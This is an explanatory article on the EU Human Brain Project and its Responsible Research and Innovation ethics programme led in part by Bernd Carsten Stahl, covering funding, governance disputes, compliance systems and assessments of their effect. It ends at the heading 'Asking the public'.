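# Responsible Research and Innovation in the EU Human Brain Project and the Work of Bernd Carsten Stahl

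## What was the Human Brain Project, and why did it have an ethics programme?

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European Union research programme that combined neuroscience and computing and ran from October 2013 to September 2023. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries took part, according to *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project's own closing account. A small share of the money went to philosophers, social scientists and ethicists, who did research and provided ethics services within the project. They organised their work under Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), an approach meant to align the process and results of research with the values, needs and expectations of society. Bernd Carsten Stahl, a scholar of technology ethics, served as the project's Ethics Director.

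### Aims and money

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene as its first two "flagships". The flagship scheme gave very large consortia ten years to pursue an ambitious goal, and only three flagships received funding (Stahl and Bitsch, 2023, *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*). The record of the Human Brain Project's first grant in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives the aim as understanding the human brain and its diseases and "ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". The researchers were to start by building six computing platforms, for neuroinformatics, brain simulation, high-performance computing, medical informatics, neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates networks of nerve cells) and neurorobotics. The same record lists "a policy of Responsible Innovation" among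 the tasks of the opening phase.

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne who founded the project and first directed it, promised much more. He claimed that within ten years the project would simulate the human brain in a computer, down to its cells. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that the project did not achieve this.

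Published figures for the HBP's budget run from about €400 million to €1.2 billion, mostly because they count different things. The €1 billion figure was a target. *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (European Commission, 2013) announced that each flagship was "set to receive one billion euros". *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (Abbott, 2013) put the Commission's share at half a billion. According to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), about €430 million from the Commission would pay for a core project. For the other half, scientists across Europe would have to win grants from national, regional or private funders and then pass a selection by the HBP's management. Frégnac and Laurent, both neuroscientists, called this second half "entirely hypothetical".

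They were largely right. The project ended with €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. Other sources supplied about €200 million, well under half of what the plan required of them. Both the project's closing account and EBRAINS's *Human Brain Project* page state that the €607 million includes partner contributions. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, the Commission's expert panel (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole sum as EU funding, which looks like a mistake.

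The ethics team put the budget at about €450 million in *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2021) but gave no breakdown. Two years later, Stahl and Bitsch described a core budget of more than €400 million, plus national and other funding. The €450 million therefore probably covers only the core project, and it is slightly more than the Commission finally paid.

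The ethics work received about 4.5% of this funding, according to Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues (2019) in *The Human Brain Project*. If that share held for all ten years, the total would be about €18 million of EU money. Stahl and colleagues wrote that, "to the best of our knowledge", this was the largest investment in RRI in any one project or programme. They gave no figures for other projects, but the claim seems plausible because few research projects of any kind had a budget of this size.

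### The revolt of 2014

The project depended on outside money, which gave its critics some leverage. In spring 2014 the HBP's executives announced plans for the second phase that sharply reduced experimental neuroscience and dissolved the sub-programme on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour. All 18 of that sub-programme's principal investigators resigned. On 7 July neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). More than 150 scientists signed it at first, and more than 750 had signed by September.

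The signatories argued that the project was too narrow, its leaders governed it badly and the consortium lacked openness. They asked the Commission for a transparent review of the science and the management. If the review could not meet their conditions, they wanted the money to go to neuroscience more broadly, preferably as grants to individual investigators. If the Commission would not agree to that, they pledged not to apply for partnering projects and to urge their colleagues not to apply either. This was a serious threat because half the planned budget was to come through those projects.

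Frégnac and Laurent, the latter a signatory, set out the scientific case. They argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless it is constrained by data and tests a definite hypothesis, and that in 2014 neuroscience lacked even a detailed map of the connections between neurons to guide one. Defenders of the HBP replied that biologists had once attacked the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent thought this a poor comparison because the genome project had well-defined goals and its difficulties were mostly technical. They also objected that the Commission had given one institution and three principal investigators control of nearly all decisions, whereas the graphene flagship had put every subproject leader on its executive board. Markram, however, told the journalist Miryam Naddaf that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

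The Commission at first trusted the evaluation already under way to deal with the complaints, but agreed to examine the project's management, according to *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014), a report by the news service Science|Business. In September 2014 the HBP's board of directors opened a formal mediation, with a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-member executive committee, which included Markram, with a larger body. The mediators' report appeared that March, although Pipa and colleagues give the year as 2014, before the mediation began. The mediators recommended fewer activities, objectives achievable in the time available, the return of cognitive and systems neuroscience, open calls for outside researchers, and an accurate public statement of the project's mission.

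After these reforms the HBP mainly built infrastructure. It launched its six platforms in 2016 and spent its last three years joining them into EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure that offers brain atlases, data, simulation tools and computing power to scientists elsewhere. The original proposal, as Pipa and colleagues quote it, had already set out "to build an integrated ICT infrastructure", with emulating the brain as the ultimate goal. The later project kept the first aim and put less emphasis on the second. Frégnac and Laurent had complained in 2014 that the HBP was turning into "an expensive database-management project". The reforms restored cognitive neuroscience, as critics had wanted, but the database work continued.

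### Why the founders wanted ethics inside

Planning for the ethics programme began before the quarrel, which was over science and management. It started in 2011 at a meeting at the Collège de France in Paris, chaired by the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux. Changeux and the philosopher Kathinka Evers describe the meeting in their preface to *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), edited by Lise Bitsch. They recall that many natural scientists still regarded ethical and social concerns as something for other people to deal with and fund. They also stress that neuroscientists, as well as humanities scholars, proposed bringing those concerns into the project.

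Changeux and Evers had reasons for the programme beyond avoiding harm. The brain is the seat of identity and personality, so findings about it can affect how people understand themselves. They also held that social and cultural values shape research plans and the interpretation of results, and that culture may shape the developing brain itself. On this view, philosophy and social science could contribute to the neuroscience but needed a research budget to do so. Changeux and Evers judge that other large brain projects include ethics more narrowly, as a regulatory activity. This comparison is the founders' own and favours the HBP, though the budget share supports their description of the HBP itself.

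Salles and colleagues say the HBP gave weight to ethics because the project recognised early that its research would raise ethical issues, and because the EU promoted RRI through Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The EU's promotion cannot by itself explain a meeting held in 2011, before Horizon 2020 began, but it helps to explain why the ethics programme, once planned, took the form of RRI.

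### What RRI means

Stahl and Bitsch quote three definitions of responsible research and innovation (RRI). René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked at the European Commission, described it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and "societal actors" become "mutually responsive to each other", with the aim of making innovation and its marketable products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten defined "responsible innovation" as "taking care of the future", which people do by acting together as stewards of today's research and new technology. The European Union's definition comes from the Rome Declaration of 2014, which describes RRI as an ongoing process of "aligning research and innovation to the values, needs and expectations of society".

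Stahl and Bitsch consider the three compatible, and for most purposes they are. Von Schomberg's version is the most demanding because it sets standards for products as well as for the process. All three share an idea of responsibility that Stahl and colleagues explain. This responsibility goes beyond obeying the law and belongs jointly to researchers, funders, policy makers and the public. They exercise it in advance by steering research towards good ends, whereas older notions of responsibility dealt mainly with blame after the event.

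A laboratory head could do little with these definitions alone, but two more practical schemes were available. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten had given responsible innovation four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, turned these into the AREA framework. Under this framework, researchers think through the possible uses and effects of their work (anticipate), examine its purposes and assumptions (reflect), bring other people, including the public, into the discussion (engage), and let all this influence what they do (act).

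The European Commission worked instead with six "keys", which are topics where the AREA framework has activities. The HBP addressed all six, but it divided them between the ethics team and other parts of the project, as Stahl and colleagues set out:

| EU key | Who held it in the HBP |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The ethics team |
| Public engagement | The ethics team |
| Governance | The ethics team, for governance in support of RRI |
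| Open access | Mainly other parts of the project |
| Gender | Project management at first, the ethics team in the last phase |
| Science education | Project management, through its education programme |

The team took the AREA framework as its main guide. This is understandable, since anyone can anticipate or reflect on any subject, whereas others were responsible for half of the keys for most of the decade. This division of responsibility was awkward in a project whose main product was shared data. The ethics team dealt with data protection, while responsibility for open data lay mostly outside the team. The two can conflict, for example when brain scans come from identifiable patients.

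Stahl and colleagues also read "act" broadly, to cover everything that helps scientists meet their responsibilities, including legal compliance. This goes beyond the "responsiveness" of the 2013 definition, which concerns readiness to change the course of research, since a project can comply with every regulation without changing course.

### Who did the work

Until April 2020, most of this work was done in the Ethics and Society subproject, one of twelve in the HBP. Changeux and Evers were its first leaders, and its strands matched the four AREA activities fairly closely. Nikolas Rose led the Foresight Lab at King's College London, which studied possible future uses of the research. Evers, at Uppsala University, led the work on philosophy and neuroethics. Neuroethics examines the ethics of brain research and, in Evers's version, the concepts that neuroscientists use, such as consciousness.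 Lars Klüver of the Danish Board of Technology Foundation ran public engagement and was deputy leader of the subproject. Stahl led ethics management, the service side of the programme.

In April 2020 the HBP replaced its twelve subprojects with nine work packages and turned all its activities towards EBRAINS. The Ethics and Society subproject disappeared. In its place came a smaller work package on RRI, under Bitsch and the philosopher Arleen Salles, with five tasks:

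- coordination and management, under Bitsch
- research on RRI, under Stahl
- neuroethics and engagement, under Salles
- ethics coordination and communication, under Stahl
- gender and diversity, under Karin Grasenick

Other ethics work moved into the scientific and infrastructure packages, where social scientists and neuroethicists now worked alongside the people building EBRAINS. This work included philosophical research, community building, data governance and ethics support.

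According to Changeux and Evers, the dispersal happened because the collaborations had gone so well that ethics could become part of everyone's work. Bitsch and Salles, in their introduction to the same volume, say more simply that the whole project was reorganising around its infrastructure. That explanation seems sufficient, and it also fits the fact that one strand, the Foresight Lab's work, ended in 2020.

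### Bernd Carsten Stahl

Unlike the neuroscientist and the philosopher who led the subproject, Stahl came to the HBP from the study of computing. For most of the project he worked at the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester. By March 2023 he was also publishing from the School of Computer Science at the University of Nottingham. He studies the ethics of information technology, particularly how to make ethical reflection part of the daily work of people who build it. For example, he has written about ORBIT's self-assessment tool for developers of computing technology. ORBIT is a British service for responsible innovation.

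As Ethics Director, Stahl was responsible for ethics management, which was only part of the ethics programme. It covered compliance with ethical and legal rules, data protection, and support for the Ethics Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, and for the ethics rapporteurs, a network of scientists who reported on ethical issues from within their own research teams. Changeux and Evers first led the programme as a whole, and Bitsch and Salles led the work package that followed. After 2020, Stahl led two of the five tasks in the new work package.

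He was both a researcher in the programme and its administrator. Early on, the group drew up an "ethics map" of the issues that the HBP's research might raise in the short and long term. Stahl looked back on the map in Bitsch's anthology and found that the issues had changed at only a modest pace. He concluded that a team that keeps talking to the scientists and learns from past cases can foresee a project's ethical issues with reasonable accuracy.

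## How did ethics support and compliance work?

In its last phase the HBP had more than 100 separate tasks, from theoretical neuroscience to building computer platforms. Some of its scientists studied patients or healthy volunteers, some experimented on animals, including primates, and many handled personal data. They also worked under different national laws. In Bitsch's anthology, William Knight, a member of the ethics support team, counts more than 45 countries over the whole decade, compared with 19 in the project's closing account.

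Local ethics committees already reviewed the most sensitive studies, those on people or animals. Before such research begins, the lead scientist normally describes its ethical issues to the committee, which approves the study, rejects it or asks for changes. The HBP's central ethics team had no authority to take over these reviews, but it had to show the European Commission that the whole project complied.

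### Why the team rejected a yes/no check

Asking each lead researcher whether the local committee had approved the study, and filing the answer, would have been the easiest method. Knight explains that this would have presented ethics to researchers as an administrative exercise, and they might well have concluded that it was unimportant.

Pressure from the funder probably mattered as much. Knight also reports that reviewers found the project's early attempts at ethics management unsatisfactory because they did not capture the research fully enough to show compliance. Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Research Ethics*, likewise trace ethics support to a call to correct "shortcomings in compliance", and they admit that its later emphasis on dialogue "did not follow a master plan".

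A yes/no answer about ethics approval is also incomplete, because a local committee's approval of a study may not cover what happens when the data leave the hospital for a platform that scientists in other countries use. In *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data* (2019), Fothergill, Knight and colleagues ask who is then responsible for the data, which law governs them, and what rights the original patients or volunteers still have.

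### From questionnaire to registry

The team first sent the leader of every task a questionnaire modelled on the EU's ethics self-assessment for research grants. The issues ranged from the treatment of animals to the possibility of machine consciousness, according to *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project* by Rainey, Stahl and colleagues. The team sorted the answers and assigned a follow-up action wherever it saw an ethical issue. Many tasks that only built software needed no approval, so the team instead talked with those researchers about future effects.

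When a task needed approval, the team asked for evidence. For research on people, this meant the approval itself, the information sheets and consent forms, and an account of how the researchers would protect sensitive data. A specialist in human research read the consent papers, and the project's Data Protection Officer examined the handling of personal data. Salles and colleagues describe separate reviews for human research data, clinical data, animal data and data from models. Two questions came up repeatedly in medical studies: what to do when a scan reveals an unexpected illness, and who may consent for a patient who cannot. The team refused to write blanket answers and settled these questions study by study.

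When a task joined the project, the HBP checked it and recorded the results in the Ethics Registry, an encrypted database that linked each task to its ethical issues, its permissions, the researcher responsible and any outstanding actions. The Commission's reviewers could consult the registry. When researchers later uploaded data to an HBP platform, data curators checked the accompanying papers against it.

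The ethics team wrote standard procedures for recurring problems. For unusual ones, it drafted an action plan that defined the issue, named the affected tasks, listed open questions and set a review date. It then discussed the draft with the scientists who would have to carry it out.

The checks worked best for new European studies. Older datasets had often passed through several institutions and lost their paperwork, and scientists tended to assume that a widely used public dataset had been lawful from the start. The team treated an approval from one EU country as equal to an approval from any other, but Fothergill and colleagues concede that the team could not assume this for data from outside the EU.

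### Rapporteurs, one-pagers and yearly meetings

Documents show only the problems that somebody thought to ask about. The ethics team interviewed the subproject leaders and surveyed the project's members, and found that disciplines understood ethics differently and that it needed steadier contact with the scientists. The project then appointed ethics rapporteurs at the advisory board's suggestion. Each subproject had at least one, usually a researcher who kept up with the work as it changed, and each rapporteur had a partner on the board.

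Once a year, the rapporteurs presented their group's activities, ethical problems and questions for the future at a "trilateral" meeting. Guerrero (2023), in *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP*, names the three parties as the work package, the Ethics Director and the Ethics Advisory Board. Knight describes the meetings as talks between ethics support and the scientists and managers of a work package, and does not include the board. The meetings produced the "one-pager", a short list of a work package's ethical issues, which the group updated every year.

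The one-pagers that Guerrero compiled in the project's last year are uneven. Brain modellers worried that other people would gradually, without noticing, use a model for purposes it wasn't designed for. The supercomputing centres listed their energy consumption. Researchers in the work package on brain-inspired computing and robotics thought many of their tasks were too fundamental to raise clear ethical issues, and some did not know that the project offered ethical support, seven years after the rapporteurs had met the advisory board in March 2016. Turnover may partly explain this, since Rainey and colleagues had already warned that the programme lost its contacts when staff changed jobs.

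### Concerns, complaints and data rules

Scientists and members of the public could also bypass the rapporteurs and raise ethical questions about the project's work through its public website, the Point of Registration. Rainey and colleagues report that the website received submissions, but not how many or what happened to them.

Complaints about research integrity went to an ombudsperson. In the last phase this function belonged to the management work package, whose governance staff received complaints at a dedicated email address. Guerrero identifies a difficulty with this arrangement, because those staff reported to the leaders of the work package that managed the project. The leaders agreed that complaints would stay confidential, but anyone with a complaint about management had to trust that agreement.

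The project needed rules for handling data as well as checks. Before the HBP opened its platforms in March 2016, the ethics manager prompted the creation of a provisional working group on data protection. The group's main product was the terms and conditions of the Collaboratory, the project's shared online workspace. After the ethics team's 2017 Opinion on data protection, the project set up a Data Governance Working Group, with members from across the HBP, to write data policy, and appointed the Data Protection Officer. In Bitsch's anthology, Damian Eke also lists committees that reviewed access to data.

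### The advisory board

In 2014 the HBP appointed two committees of outside experts, one with nine members to advise on ethical, legal and social aspects and one with six to advise on research ethics. Three former members, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, recall in Bitsch's anthology that the mandates were so vague that the committees spent their first period working out what to do.

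They soon decided that the division was a mistake. Local committees already reviewed research ethics under national law, so the HBP's own research ethics committee had no function. Sharing huge datasets, reconciling conflicting laws and deciding who in the organisation was responsible for what were new problems that came with such a large project, and they fit neither category. In 2015 the two committees merged into the nine-member Ethics Advisory Board.

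The new board concentrated on the organisation itself. Its members worried that a project could become "too big to fail", which would give people a reason not to raise problems. They wanted clear responsibility for each issue, routine declarations of interest from scientists, managers and the board itself, and openness unless somebody gave a public reason for secrecy. They helped introduce the registration of concerns, the ombudsperson and the designated researcher in every subproject. The members were volunteers. Over time, experts in robotics and information systems joined the board.

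### Who could say no?

In *Realising Ethics and Responsible Innovation in a Large Neuroinformatics Project*, Stahl (2022) describes two ethics posts in the project's governance: the Ethics Director and the leader of the RRI work package, who sat on the Science and Infrastructure Board, which the Ethics Advisory Board advised. Those responsible for ethics therefore had good access to the leadership, but others held most of the formal power.

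| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Local ethics committees and authorities | Approve or refuse a study |
| Lead researchers | Run the study and answer to those authorities |
| Ethics support | Request and check documents, but not approve a study |
| Data Protection Officer | Raise concerns and advise on personal data |
| Data Governance Working Group | Write data policy for the project |
| Ethics Advisory Board | Advise, on request or on its own initiative |
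| European Commission | Review and audit the project, and demand further reports |

The ethics team had one veto, over outside groups applying to become partnering projects. Applicants had to complete an ethics form, and the Science and Infrastructure Board could select only applications that the RRI work package had cleared. Neither Rainey and colleagues nor Fothergill and colleagues describe any power to stop work already under way. Stahl and colleagues leave open how to enforce the process in a conflict and what sanctions to apply.

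In CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical direction of the HBP for the public interest*, Stahl defends this arrangement, saying that in most cases "there is no final ethical arbiter" and that open communication should produce consensus. This is a reasonable view of ethics, but an organisation still needs a way to decide when consensus fails. As a small example, the project required its governing bodies to provide declarations of interest. Guerrero records that three members of one body did not supply the information despite repeated requests, and mentions no consequence.

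### An illustration: sharing brain scans

In a hypothetical case, a hospital team in the HBP wants to put several hundred MRI scans of patients' heads on a shared platform. Software can reconstruct a patient's face from a head scan, so the team has deleted the face from every image and considers the scans anonymous. A colleague objects that brains also differ from person to person, so somebody with another scan of the same patient might match the two.

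The disagreement matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers pseudonymised data but not anonymous data. Pseudonymised data carry no names, but somebody could still link them to a person using further information.

A yes/no check would only require the team to report that its local committee had approved the study. In the HBP, under the process Fothergill and colleagues describe for clinical data, ethics support would read the consent forms to see what the patients had agreed to, and the Data Protection Officer would examine the claim of anonymity. The team could ask its rapporteur for help or take the question to the Data Governance Working Group, which could use the dispute to set a policy for all scans. The issue could also go into the one-pager and come up at the yearly meeting. Before release, the curators would compare the team's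 papers with the registry.

These conversations might well lead to a third option. Researchers in the HBP's work package on cognition and consciousness, who worried that full anonymisation would spoil their data, suggested giving a range around the true values in the accompanying information, which makes a person harder to identify. The project's Medical Informatics Platform went further by keeping pseudonymised records on a server for the hospital's own staff, while outside researchers could query only an anonymised copy and received only aggregate results. That would suit a team that wants to share statistics, but not one whose colleagues need the images themselves.

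If the two sides still disagree, the published procedure provides only for further dialogue, though the curators could presumably hold back the upload. A data protection officer has an advisory role, and the hospital is legally responsible if it decides why and how to use the scans. A national data protection authority, which is outside the project, could forbid the sharing.

### Meta-responsibility

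Two theories lay behind this system. Rainey and colleagues argue that every researcher in the HBP is responsible for ethics. Somebody still has to keep track of who is responsible to whom, and for what, and they give this job to ethics management. They call it "meta-responsibility", a responsibility for how other people's responsibilities are arranged and met.

The idea draws heavily on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who looked for a kind of responsibility suited to the effects of collective action. It should be more than the sum of individual accountability but should not let individuals shift their duties onto institutions. Rainey and colleagues therefore locate responsibility in the quality of the project's discussions. Participants must involve the right people and ask good questions, and they share the duty to fix a discussion that fails.

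Rainey and colleagues also use the philosopher Nicole Vincent's list of six meanings of "responsibility": capacity, cause, role, outcome, virtue and liability. Of these, their own theory works well for roles, because the registry attached a named researcher, an action and a timeline to each issue. It is much weaker on liability, because when a discussion fails, everyone who contributed to it shares the duty to act, but Rainey and colleagues do not say who is liable if nobody acts.

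In practice, the project sometimes divided responsibility more conventionally. The one-pager for the Medical Informatics Platform calls the hospitals and research centres that own the data "the only stakeholders responsible for ethics compliance", and leaves the risk of misuse with the end-users. This is hard to reconcile with Apel's shared responsibility because it leaves very little responsibility with the people who built and ran the platform, though it may be sensible legal drafting.

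### Discourse ethics

The second theory comes from Apel and Jürgen Habermas. Immanuel Kant had asked each person to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. Apel and Habermas doubt that anyone can judge this alone, so they want people to test principles by discussing them together. For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as a participant in a practical discussion.

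Stahl and colleagues criticise ordinary research ethics by this standard. A committee judges a study in advance, based on what its members know, and may miss what nobody could foresee. It concentrates on protecting individual participants, so it tends to miss wider social effects. It also assumes that the research has a good aim, which is plausible for a study of disease but less so for computing, where one technique can serve many ends. Once a study is approved, scientists can treat ethics as finished, or as a specialist's job. Research ethics therefore does to some degree "the opposite of what ethics should do" by closing questions that it ought to open.

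The charge is right about what committees leave out, but less fair about closure, which is sometimes useful. Before a volunteer enters a scanner, somebody needs to have decided whether the study is safe, and a committee that can refuse a study protects people in a way that a conversation cannot. The HBP could keep its discussions open partly because local committees had settled the urgent questions. Stahl and colleagues conclude that a discourse-based approach is "the only way forward", but in their own case dialogue supplemented the committees rather than replacing them.

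The HBP also fell short of Habermas's standard, as any real organisation would. Scientists, ethicists and outside advisers attended the trilateral meetings, while patients and citizens mostly took part through separate public events. Laboratory animals cannot take part in a discussion. Stahl and colleagues admit that junior researchers, professors and Commission officials do not talk as equals, but reply, following Habermas, that people need to imagine an ideal discussion in order to hold a real one. A more practical reply would be that the Point of Registration and the ombudsperson gave junior scientists some way to bypass senior ones. Stahl and colleagues also raise the objections that well-organised groups could capture an open debate and that the approach costs far more than routine form-filling, using money that could have gone to science.

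As evidence for their approach, Stahl and colleagues point to the network of ethics contacts across the project, the privacy-sensitive design of the medical informatics work, close cooperation between neuroinformatics and compliance staff, the appointment of the Data Protection Officer, and continuing discussions about data and about military and similar uses. They concede that they have no baseline because nobody can know how the HBP would have developed under another system.

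Most of this evidence shows that the structures existed and that scientists used them. It does not show that dialogue achieved more than compliance alone would have, because the GDPR already requires privacy by design and obliges many organisations that process health data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The evidence also comes from people who ran the system. Fothergill and her three co-authors, all of whom also co-wrote *Beyond Research Ethics*, acknowledge that working inside the project can lead to "a degree of self-censorship". Better evidence would be a named study that researchers changed because of these conversations after it already had its approvals, but Stahl and colleagues do not describe one.

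## Did it work, and who says so?

Many of the published judgements on the ethics programme come from people who worked in it or advised it. They saw what happened in meetings closed to outsiders, but they had reputations to protect, so their admissions of failure deserve more trust than their praise. Outside critics had less of a stake in the programme's success, but they also had less information about it.

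### The people who ran it

In 2021 Stahl and colleagues drew lessons from more than eight years of RRI in the HBP. Most of the 16 authors belonged to the ethics team. They used an informal method, debating their experiences among themselves and writing down what seemed important. They were fairly critical of their own work.

The most important admission by Stahl and colleagues is that compliance tended to dominate the rest of their RRI work. A legal duty is easy to explain to a busy laboratory head. When the GDPR came into force, researchers across the project paid attention and the HBP found resources for a Data Protection Officer. It was much harder to make the case for thinking about artificial consciousness, which may never exist. Stahl and colleagues accept that scientists must obey the law and that laws often express widely shared moral views, but they worried that people would come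 to see RRI as little more than following rules.

They also report that the team's philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and administrators disagreed about what RRI was, and that the disagreement resurfaced while they were writing the article. Some scientists were eager to discuss the social side of their work, and others thought it a distraction. Several scientists raised their own ethical complaint that bureaucracy was taking up time and money meant for research. Writers on RRI rarely treat this as an RRI problem. It probably deserved more attention in the HBP, where the ethics team's questionnaires, registry and yearly meetings added to the paperwork.

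Success was hard to prove, partly because nobody had defined it. The project counted papers published, ethics approvals reviewed and workshops held. These figures measure the team's activity but not whether anyone changed an experiment because of it. Stahl and colleagues say it remained difficult to find evidence of the wider change in research culture that RRI is supposed to bring. They add that ethicists inside a project may lose their critical distance, and that its leaders may use them to make risky science look legitimate.

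The Foresight Lab reached a similar conclusion about its own work. In Bitsch's anthology, Christine Aicardi, Saheli Datta Burton, Tara Mahfoud, Michael Reinsborough and Nikolas Rose write that they made some researchers more aware of social questions, but that foresight needs a way to affect research priorities. They argue that this requires involving social scientists early and giving them an accepted role with the governing bodies. Early involvement is difficult in practice. Some of the HBP's brain simulation work, for example, grew out of the Blue Brain Project, which Markram had started in Lausanne in 2005.

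The lab can cite one definite effect on the science. In June 2015 it brought brain modellers from inside and outside the HBP to a workshop in Switzerland, where they discussed how their rival approaches might work together. The workshop began a conversation with the makers of The Virtual Brain, a platform for simulating activity across the whole brain. They later joined the project, and their platform became one of its key components. The lab's members call this result unexpected. It shows that social scientists could change who worked with whom in the HBP, but the ethics of the research stayed the same.

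Aicardi and Mahfoud later studied how the project's scientists collaborated, formally and informally. They found that making collaboration visible took a lot of work, and that some collaborations never carried over into the infrastructure. The lab's members therefore warn that EBRAINS could lose part of the HBP's community if it recognises only the formal links.

### The advisers

Bringedal, Christen and Domingo-Ferrer, the three former members of the Ethics Advisory Board, were somewhat more independent of the programme, as unpaid volunteers who did not run it. They were not fully independent, since Bringedal, a former chair of the board, also co-wrote the 2021 article.

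In Bitsch's anthology, the three advisers count the new channels for sharing information and raising concerns as a success, but an insufficient one. They found no effective answer to two problems that they consider inherent in many large projects. The first, which had worried them before, is that a project can be "too big to fail". The second is "optimism bias", the tendency to expect too much of one's own project. Scientists who compete for scarce money have a reason to oversell what they can do, and the advisers suspect that ethicists do the same.

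The HBP's history supports them. Markram's ten-year promise was extremely optimistic, and it took the revolt of 2014 to moderate the project's aims. In fairness to the advisers, the project appointed their committees only that year.

The board's members also never had an overall view of what personal data the HBP's teams were collecting or where it went. They eventually restricted themselves to the larger issues that coordinators and team leaders submitted to them. This was a serious weakness, because the people with the most to lose from an awkward question could often decide whether to raise it with the board.

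The three advisers recommend that a project write its ethics committee's mandate before it appoints the members. They think that paying members need not compromise their independence, and that unpaid members may neglect the work. They also want committees to take on less. They think that asking an ethics committee to examine the social effects of new technology may do more harm than good, because the task is too big for it.

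### The outsiders

In *Human Brain Project: Ethics Management statt Prozeduralisierung von Reflexivität?* (2018), the sociologist Sabine Maasen compared RRI's promise to make the production of knowledge more democratic with the HBP's publicly available material. She found "highly orchestrated bureaucratic arrangements and procedures" instead, and concluded that the HBP framed RRI mainly as "ethics management" and hardly integrated it into research practice or public discourse. On her account, RRI in the HBP served to support big science.

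Public documents are good evidence of how a project presents itself but weaker evidence of what happens in its laboratories. They record little of what a rapporteur and a colleague say to each other, for example. Stahl and colleagues could have made this point in reply to Maasen, but they gave Maasen only one sentence, saying that criticism "in general terms" was not surprising when success is so hard to demonstrate.

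In the rest of their article, they concede much of the charge. They write that RRI often remained a separate and self-referential activity, mostly the concern of the RRI team, and that in practice it was still imposed on scientists from outside. Maasen worked from published material and the team from its own experience, yet they reached similar conclusions. The dominance of compliance and the weak connection to daily research are therefore the best-supported findings about the programme.

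René von Schomberg, whose definition of RRI the team had used, was a friendlier outsider. He spoke at the team's conference in February 2023 and wrote an essay for Bitsch's anthology. He judged that the HBP had gone beyond the state of the art and had "certainly contributed to a more responsible research approach". But he thought it had yet to deal properly with responsible innovation, meaning what companies and doctors later make from the research.

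His argument starts with electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the patient's brain. Doctors in Italy first used it in 1938. American regulators first treated the equipment as a medical device in 1976, and according to von Schomberg they did not discuss requiring approval before sale until 2011. How the therapy works is still poorly understood. He fears that open HBP data will lead to many more brain devices like this, but with algorithms that companies may keep secret, so that neither regulators nor other scientists can check them. The HBP had an office to help companies use its results, and he thought it worked on the usual assumption that any innovation with commercial potential deserves support.

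He proposed that regulators approve such devices before they go on sale, that experts assess which of the HBP's data are likely to produce real knowledge, and that companies using the data follow a code of conduct, perhaps as part of their licence. Some of his facts are unreliable. For example, he puts the HBP's grant at slightly over €1 billion, more than twice what the Commission paid. But his main point doesn't depend on the amount, and the team had seen the gap too. It planned research on commercialisation in 2021 and held a workshop on technology transfer in November 2022 that led to recommendations. Unlike recommendations, a licence condition would bind companies, but it would also make the data less open, and openness was a large part of what EBRAINS had to offer.

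### What the figures measure

The programme also reported results in numbers. All of them come from the project's own members, although the Commission's reviewers awarded the ethics rating.

| Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| First "excellent" rating in May 2022, after unsatisfactory early reviews | The Commission reviewers' opinion of the project's ethics work |
| 16% in September 2017, 36% in January 2022 | Women among scientists in leadership positions |
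| More than 3,300 citizens in the first seven years | People who took part in three large public engagement efforts |
| More than 450 citizens and 25 experts in 2021–22 | People who took part in the last engagement exercise |
| Target of 150 exceeded by 70% | Attendance at RRI training |

The ethics rating is the most independent of these. Knight, who reports it in Bitsch's anthology, managed ethics compliance, but the reviewers awarded the rating. The rating is good evidence that the compliance system improved a great deal. But it came in the project's second-to-last review, almost nine years after the start, so most of the HBP's research took place before reviewers rated the system excellent.

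The share of women in leadership more than doubled. Karin Grasenick and Pilar Flores Romero, who describe the gender work in the same volume, say this proves their approach successful. The measures were substantial: two action plans, a mentoring programme, a diversity committee that advised the directorate, and letters in which leaders personally committed themselves. But the reorganisation of April 2020 also changed many of the leadership posts, and without a comparison nobody can tell how much the measures contributed. Grasenick and Flores Romero also propose a stricter test, that women should hold the same share of posts at every career level as they do among doctoral students and postdocs, but they do not report how the 36% compares with that share.

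Two accounts judge attendance at the training differently. George Ogoh, writing in Bitsch's anthology, calls it encouraging because the programme had passed its target six months before the training was due to end. Stahl and Bitsch say that take-up "was not overwhelming" and that typically fewer than half of those who applied turned up, perhaps because people were tired of online meetings after the pandemic.

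Both accounts can be true because the target was only 150 attendees. Exceeding it by 70% means about 255 people came, which would average about 15 for each of the programme's 17 modules. If fewer than half of applicants came, more than 500 had applied. By contrast, the HBP's general education programme had more than 5,500 participants, according to Geminiani, Kathrein and colleagues (2024) in *Interdisciplinary and Collaborative Training in Neuroscience*. It also offered a separate course on research ethics and the effects of research on society. Participants in the RRI training seem to have liked it. More than 90% of the survey responses were positive, but only about half of the participants responded.

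### Asking the public

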